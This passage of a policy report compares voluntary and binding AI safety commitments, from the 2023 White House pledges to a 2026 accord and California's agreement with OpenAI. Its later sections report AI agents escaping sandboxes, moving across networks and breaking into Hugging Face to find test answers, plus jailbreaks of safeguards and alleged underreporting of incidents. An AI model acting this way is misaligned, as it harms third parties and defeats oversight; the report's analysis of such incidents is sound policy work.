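- Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify compliance every quarter, and face personal civil and criminal penalties if they do so falsely.
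- Facebook must review every new product for privacy before launch, and report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days.

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) argues that the violations followed directly from a business that makes money by tracking its users. On this view, better supervision does not address the cause, because Facebook still earns more when it collects more data. Similarly, an agreement that improves an AI developer's reporting does not weaken its reasons to release models quickly.

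The stricter monitoring did produce a more critical report. According to MLex, the first independent assessment under the new order found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. This doesn't prove that users' privacy improved, but a monitor that finds faults is more useful to the FTC than one that certifies the company during a breach.

Facebook's 2012 order with the FTC was enforceable, but it did not prevent the breach, and monitoring under the order did not catch it. The order still helped because its promises were binding when the facts emerged. Unlike AI developers with their voluntary commitments, Facebook could not revise the terms on its own, and the FTC could seek a penalty if the company broke a specific promise.

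### What gets firms to do more

In Britain, the most effective pressure came from a tax that applied to each plant regardless of what its rivals did. The American chemical companies faced no real penalty for ignoring their own code, and members of the programme did not pollute less than comparable firms. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reported that Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of American voluntary environmental programmes and concluded that they fell short of expectations.

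One of these schemes, 33/50, asked companies to cut certain emissions by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Some researchers found that it led to significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect disappears after controlling for changes that affected all firms in those years. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, found evidence that companies cut pollution voluntarily partly to avoid enforcement and boycotts.

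However, an explicit threat may not be the best way to get firms to keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had committed to policing their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. The plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because firms that sign under pressure care more about signing than about doing the work. Plants with poor records were the least likely to keep their word.

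This finding is weaker support for purely voluntary agreements than it may seem, because the Clean Air Act bound all of these plants and inspectors could visit them whether or not they had promised anything. It suggests that a government should inspect the whole industry regularly and worry less about threatening one company in negotiations, and that a regulator should not expect a pledge to reform the developer with the worst record.

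The American nuclear industry comes closest to combining self-regulation with a strong regulator. The operators' association inspected its members and twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then inspect for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite a study in which Joseph Rees judged the association highly successful, but they note that few companies were involved and that regulation limited competition between them. There are also few frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely.

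The evidence for any general rule is thin. The evidence on car makers has no comparison group, and the Facebook case covers a single company. The British study can't show whether the agreements achieved anything, and the two estimates of how many chemical accidents Responsible Care prevented differ by a factor of more than four. The studies with comparison groups also concern outcomes that a government could measure, such as electricity use and toxic emissions.

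King and Lenox warn that research like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because it relied on a law that made members and non-members report the same emissions data. A similar study of AI agreements would need a government to require the same safety reports from developers that sign and those that refuse, starting before anyone signs.

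## What AI developers did with their voluntary commitments

When AI developers made their first promises to the White House in 2023, no government required them to report on their safety work, so researchers could check the promises only against what the companies chose to publish. Judging by those publications, the average signatory had done about half of what it promised by the end of 2024. Developers have since signed more specific commitments, and in December 2026 six of them agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, though they still face no penalty if they don't.

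### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders probe their models for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
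- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model
- encourage outsiders to find and report security flaws
- help people recognise images and sound made by AI
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short
- research the risks that AI poses to society
- use AI to work on large problems such as cancer and climate change.

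The official text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), sets no end date and says the companies intend to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect. Congress has passed no such law, and the commitments remained in place when President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's executive order on AI.

In July 2023, the commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released. A company whose next model merely equalled GPT-4 could have released it untested without breaking its commitments. For the companies that signed in September, the White House widened the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

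### How the 16 companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise about model weights became three indicators: whether the company has security practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. They then searched each company's blog posts, technical papers, policies and similar documents. A company earned a point if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it was doing what the indicator described.

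The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, equivalent to four. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced models, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. This is one of the more important promises because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, while the other 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

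One reason is that the White House asked every company to make the same commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights is a poor fit for them. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

### What the scores can't show

The scores measure disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A company that protected its weights with excellent security but never discussed it would score zero out of three, while a rival with ordinary security could earn all three points with a detailed blog post. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, so the 17% may well be too low. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues relied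 on the companies' own accounts and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without signing. One of the researchers' searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first group signed and 18 months before Apple did, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before it released the model in March 2023. Even if OpenAI would have earned all 25 of its points without signing, its score would still be 83%.

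The companies that signed earliest tended to score higher, but the reason is unclear. Signing early may have made them more careful, or the companies with the most safety work to show may have been the most willing to sign.

To separate the two, researchers would need scores on the same 30 indicators from before July 2023, and scores for similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest an easier step. Six months after signing, each company should publish a report listing what it did for each commitment and what it changed as a result. They trace much of the difficulty to the design of the 2023 commitments, which included no way to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. The wording was also often too vague to judge whether a company had done enough.

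### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to describe the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release any model it could not keep below that level.

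The signatories came from more countries than the White House group:

| Signed in Seoul | Company |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Did not publish one | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The table is based on the 12 frameworks assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 study that also reproduces G42's promises. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments after the summit. Some of the six companies in the second row had general policies on responsible AI, but general principles don't specify which abilities would make a company hold back a model.

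Ten out of 16 is a better result than it sounds, because seven of the ten companies published their first frameworks after signing at Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, so the Seoul commitments don't explain theirs. Of the other seven, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in February 2025, the month of the French summit. Companies that would have written a framework anyway had no obvious reason to finish in the same few weeks. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary commitment made AI developers do something, and that commitment had a date and an outcome that any outsider could check.

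The publication of safety frameworks is weak evidence that the frameworks were good. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August. A 2025 study scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices from all 12 would still reach only 52%. Few companies quantified the risk they would accept or specified the capability that would make them pause development. Because the criteria came from more mature industries, a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promise, but companies did agree in Seoul to set thresholds.

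Developers have weakened many of the promises in these frameworks, and they have sometimes failed to keep their 2023 promise to report on new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when it was among the best models in the world, and published its safety document about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, a category the commitments did not mention.

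The more serious doubt concerns OpenAI, the top scorer in 2024. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A score based on published documents could not have reflected those warnings. The episode shows why a regulator shouldn't treat a high disclosure score as evidence that managers listen to their safety staff, though it came two years later and doesn't show that the 83% was wrong at the time.

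### Letting governments test the models

To learn about a model without relying on the developer's description, governments have to test it themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's own institute, set up in 2023, also tested models by arrangement with developers.

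The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They examined its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming skills, and its safeguards. The American institute tried publicly known tricks for getting a model to answer forbidden questions, and in most cases they got past the model's built-in safeguards. Other developers' models had the same weakness. Anthropic was free to release the model because the institutes could report problems but could not delay a release.

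Testers can find more problems when a company gives them more access than the public has. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had let British testers use unfinished versions of its safeguards and model variants that lacked the usual refusals. American testers found two security holes in its ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. This cooperation benefited both sides and required no sanctions. Cooperation would be harder if a fault took months to fix while a competitor was about to release its own model.

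A presidential order in June 2026 extended the idea to models particularly good at hacking. Developers could give national security agencies early access for a review of up to 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

The American testers have lost much of their public role. Their office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting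 head since. It also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

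Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought staff closer to the president might get more attention and perhaps more money. As far as outsiders know, neither has happened yet, but the critics have the stronger argument about incentives, because the White House negotiated the latest safety accord and has an interest in it looking successful, much as British Treasury ministers had an interest in the 87% figure.

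The failure to publish test results matters more than whom the testers report to. Under a testing agreement the developer risks only its reputation, and it doesn't risk that if nobody publishes the results. ABC News contrasts this with the agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and sets national standards.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Duball reports that the White House also calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has one page of terms and a second page of signatures.

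The companies had just been through a run of embarrassing incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Claude models got out of Anthropic's test environments onto the internet and accessed other people's systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord has four commitments, which the signatories call layers:

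1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
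4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties.

The accord covers much less than the 2023 commitments. It contains nothing on labelling AI-made images or sharing research, for example. But it deals with the fault Wang and colleagues identified, because it at least provides for somebody to check. A company that promised in 2023 to test its models has now also promised to employ people who will report to its directors on whether it did.

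The administration then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to put the accord into practice. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It could not say what would happen to a company that failed, since no law gave it the power to penalize one. In early November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

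### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing Musk's AI business, and they agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five, from a statement the White House posted on X. The right-hand column below shows what a company could still lack after meeting each deadline.

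| Deadline | Promise | What the company could still lack |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A team that can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A finished audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Working controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Controls that meet the standards |
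| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The meeting |

The last row is looser than the other four, which the companies agreed to without qualification. The White House said each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. Some reports left out "aim to" and described the meeting as a firm obligation.

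By the end of December the companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). These could be the most useful documents of the set if they name specific protections and dates, because outsiders could then compare them with what the companies do. However, a roadmap that names neither would still meet the deadline.

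The dates are an improvement on a document that had none. They also follow the pattern of the Seoul commitments, which worked best where companies had to produce something by a known day. All five are things that managers can simply order, as were the promises that Dutch universities kept best. A company that means to comply should have no trouble hiring an auditor in four weeks. (Choosing a good one in that time is another matter, since few firms have audited the safety of an advanced AI model.)

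Several important terms remain undefined. The controls must watch models "around critical areas", but Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these areas. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but a company could argue that only some of its work in those fields is critical. The controls must also stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which leaves open whose expectations count. An engineer who had seen a model escape twice might reasonably expect a third escape, so it might not count as unexpected.

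The commitments set no deadline for finishing an audit or for having all the safeguards in operation. An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore report as late as 2029 without the company breaking its commitment. The standards due in January are internal, so auditors may end up judging each company against a standard it wrote itself. Two companies with very different safeguards could then both pass.

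### The accord and the five questions

The accord binds only its six signatories, and only morally. Amazon and Microsoft signed the commitments of July 2023 but not the accord, although both have published safety frameworks and Microsoft builds its own models. Nvidia signed the accord, but it mainly sells chips to the other signatories. A company could leave the accord, or a new developer could decline to join, without breaking any law.

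The accord mostly measures whether a company has certain arrangements, such as a team, an auditor and a committee, rather than results. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had the same weakness. The accord comes closest to measuring results in its clause against models hacking other systems. An authority could count such incidents, and several signatories would have failed that test in 2026. But the accord sets no numerical limit, and the companies would supply most of the incident reports.

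The company's own staff and an auditor it hires check whether it keeps its commitments, and they report to the board committee. Facebook's assessor approved the company's privacy controls during a breach, but even it had to report to a regulator. The task force can ask the companies questions, and according to Faisal it will do so through the industry-run Frontier Model Forum. CAISSI would be the obvious body to test the auditors' findings, if it had the staff and published its results.

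The White House statement on the December meeting also showed how closely the government and the companies are working. It reported that both agreed recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption that protects data. That may be correct, but an official who has just joined six companies in reassuring the public would find it awkward to announce a month later that one of them had missed a deadline.

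A company that breaks the accord risks only its reputation, and only if somebody notices. Anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has announced its roadmap, but it will be harder to see whether its new internal team has any real work to do. The government could punish a company in other ways, such as cancelling contracts, but it has not linked any of them to the accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, but that concerns people who use AI to do harm, not companies that break the accord.

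No rule covers who may change the terms. The companies and the task force added the December deadlines at a meeting between themselves and then announced them, and they could postpone the deadlines in the same way. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. The companies could then write the standards, hire the auditors who apply them, and decide when to revise the standards and the audits.

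## The agreement between California and OpenAI

OpenAI's agreement with California is much firmer than the White House accord, which no court can enforce and whose deadlines the companies could postpone with the task force's agreement. In October 2025 OpenAI promised the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that a safety committee would keep the power to stop it from releasing a model. The agreement names a court to settle disputes, and it ends only if both sides consent in writing. No other agreement with a frontier AI developer comes as close to a binding promise about safety. Nine months after the agreement, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Bonta eventually sued OpenAI, but under general state law rather than for breach of the agreement.

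### Why OpenAI had to negotiate

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people) benefits everyone. By 2024 it wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise capital and earn a profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object to the change. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

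OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and Bonta pressed OpenAI, it proposed instead that the nonprofit control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. This is the officials' own account, but the change of plan was probably the negotiations' largest effect, and it came months before the parties signed an agreement.

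According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*, Jennings and Bonta told OpenAI's board in a letter that the revised plan was still "subject to review". They also brought up inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children, and news reports linking similar conversations to suicides.

The two officials had strong leverage only until they approved the plan. OpenAI needed their approval once, much as Dutch universities needed a panel to approve their plans for spending new money. Once investors held shares in the new company, reversing the restructuring would have been far more disruptive than blocking it.

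Bonta was bargaining for more than safety. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which his office published, credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits to California. OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in the state.

### What OpenAI promised about safety

The memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs. Its formal parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which made promises about the company it controls.

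Paragraph 8 says the company's certificate of incorporation must require directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and to ignore the financial interests of shareholders. If delaying a model by two months would cost $500 million in sales, the directors could not weigh that loss against the danger of releasing it. They could still argue that a delay would harm humanity by helping a less careful rival, because that is an argument about the mission. Developers have used this competitive argument to loosen their safety frameworks.

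Paragraphs 9 to 11 protect the Safety and Security Committee:

- It must remain a committee of the nonprofit's board and oversee safety in both the development and the release of models.
- The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the contract, and any material amendments, to the attorney general.
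- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The last power matters because OpenAI writes its own thresholds and has loosened some of them. Even if it loosened one too far, the committee could still hold back a model that met the new standard. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't say how far in advance. Because the memorandum says the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt a release, removing that power would arguably be a breach even with notice.

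In paragraph 12, OpenAI says that it will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The attorneys general had written to the board about suicides, yet this is one of the vaguest promises in the document, since almost any measure would satisfy it.

Two paragraphs of the agreement require OpenAI to share information. The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards its mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, or more often if needed. Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before these meetings.

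The nonprofit must also give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a change to the company's charter that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine these changes, but the memorandum gives no similar right to have experts examine a model, a test or a safety failure.

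The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over the agreement. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone, which makes it much harder to rewrite than a safety framework. But its promise that the nonprofit will control the company lasts only while the nonprofit holds its special shares, and the nonprofit's own board decides whether to keep them. If the board gave them up, Bonta would probably be entitled to 21 days' notice, but he could not veto the decision under the memorandum.

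### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be, which tests OpenAI must run or how securely it must run them. It has no schedule of fines. The annual report must cover progress towards the mission, but nobody has to publish an account of whether OpenAI kept its promises. OpenAI has no specific duty to tell the attorney general about a safety incident.

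If the committee ordered OpenAI to hold back a model and the company released it anyway, that would be a clear breach, and Bonta could ask the court to intervene. But he would have to know about the order, and nobody is required to report it to him. If the committee never gives an order, he has nothing to enforce, because the memorandum lets the committee stop a release but doesn't require it to. Such powers can go unused, as when the Swiss regulator never used its strongest power against Credit Suisse.

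Paragraph 8 would be hard to enforce for a different reason. Under the memorandum, the certificate must contain the rule about directors, which anyone can check by reading the certificate. It is much harder to prove that a director privately considered the share price, and the duty itself arises under Delaware company law.

Much of the arrangement was also already in place. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that Kolter would chair the committee and that it would become an independent body overseeing the release and development of models. The memorandum describes the committee's right of approval as "consistent with current practice". The agreement's main achievement on safety was therefore to stop OpenAI from moving or weakening the committee during the restructuring. That may have been valuable, since pressure from new investors could have tempted the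 company to do so, but the agreement required OpenAI to do little that was new.

### Delaware's conditions

Jennings announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object, a day after the date on California's memorandum. The Delaware Department of Justice lists conditions that closely match Bonta's. Directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, the committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt releases, and its chair stays off the company's board. Both states also gave OpenAI a year to have a second nonprofit director who does not sit on the company's board.

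Delaware's announcement also requires advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Unlike California's memorandum, it does not mention regular meetings, annual public reports or a court for disputes. Still, OpenAI would find it harder to get a friendly official to overlook a breach, because it would need to persuade officials in both states.

### How supporters and critics read the deal

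Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized" and that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Jennings called the negotiation long and intensive and said OpenAI's new structure requires it to put safety and security first. Fortune (2025), which carried an Associated Press interview with Kolter, reported that the agreements had made his job as committee chair more significant. Kolter said the committee's remit covered the full range of safety and security issues in widely used AI systems, not only threats to human existence.

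The supporters' best argument is that the agreement gives someone outside OpenAI's management the power to block its decisions. Neither the White House commitments nor the accord gives anyone that power.

Critics doubt that the people who hold this power are independent enough to use it. When OpenAI announced the deal, LAist, a Los Angeles news site, reported that the nonprofit would be only "nominally in control". In May 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Attorney General Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's governance, and its adherence to the memorandum, provided independent oversight. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a member of the coalition, said Bonta should revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project. But because ending the agreement requires both parties' consent, Bonta can't demand better terms without a new source of pressure, such as a lawsuit.

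The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard critics published a year after the deal, says that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. These nine have to protect the mission while the company prepares to sell shares to the public. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the one-year deadline. The OpenAI Foundation confirms that Christiano sits on the safety committee and is only an observer on the company's board. The scorecard fairly calls this the bare minimum, but OpenAI did meet the deadline. Like the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, this commitment had a date and an outcome that anyone could check.

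The scorecard also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team just before the break-in at Hugging Face. It argues that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the safety committee properly. The memorandum doesn't state that duty explicitly, but it lets the nonprofit ask the company for staff and resources without charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree about what is reasonable. A committee of part-time directors could use this to get a large technical staff, but it isn't required to.

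### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only connection to the outside was a service for fetching software libraries. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they got out, based on OpenAI's account.

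The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out of the sandbox. They then took over one computer after another in OpenAI's research network until they reached one connected to the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. OpenAI said that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released.

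About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without outside help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

The committee's best-known power, halting releases, could not have prevented this because the more capable model was still in development. The committee's wider authority also covers development, so it could have asked whether the sandbox was secure. Fifteen states raised the same issue in a letter of 4 August, reproduced by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), complaining that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney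 General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the letter as a demand for transparency. Iowa and Pennsylvania were able to write to OpenAI without having an agreement with it.

According to KQED, California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The memorandum's quarterly meetings might have helped fill this gap. Bonta said in September that his office had been engaged with the incident "since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites a POLITICO story. It isn't public whether the meetings took place or whether the office learned anything from them.

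### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September 2026. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models. Bonta could have issued a subpoena without the memorandum.

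On 16 November Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company in the San Francisco Superior Court. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Meanwhile, OpenAI was assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

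The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The company allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state as saying that it instead received materials including blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, regular meetings under a cooperative agreement had not given the state the information it most wanted. No court has ruled on these allegations.

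The suit is not a claim for breach of the memorandum. The complaint's caption cites only California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public, but does not mention the memorandum. The state could still use the memorandum as evidence, for example to show what OpenAI told officials about its oversight.

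There are good reasons to leave the memorandum out of the claims. In it, OpenAI did not promise to keep its sandboxes secure, monitor its tests or report escapes. Unfair competition law provides penalties, which the memorandum does not, and a finding of public nuisance would let a judge order changes in how OpenAI works. Bonta kept these options open in 2025. Under the memorandum, the attorney general waives nothing, and both sides keep their rights in other litigation. European car makers, by contrast, signed on the assumption that they would face no new rules as long as they kept their promise.

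The fixed penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could reach a far larger figure by counting differently, for example by the number of people misled. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for an order that OpenAI stop them. That order could include the detailed duties that the memorandum lacks, as Facebook's second order with the FTC did after the first one failed.

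OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes a promise to keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The quoted remarks don't answer the allegation that OpenAI withheld details.

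Pusateri is right about other companies, since models from Anthropic and Meta also had problems in 2026. The suit could also make developers reluctant to admit incidents, because the figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself. But the state objects to the gap between what OpenAI knew and what it published, so a developer that wants to avoid a similar suit would do better to publish its full list of incidents than to stop counting them.

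### The pauses and the safety committee

OpenAI halted some of its own work at least three times in 2026. KQED reports that in July the company disclosed it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The second pause concerned another model, Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the most serious level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that it also moved resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical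 capabilities* gives both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency.

The third pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

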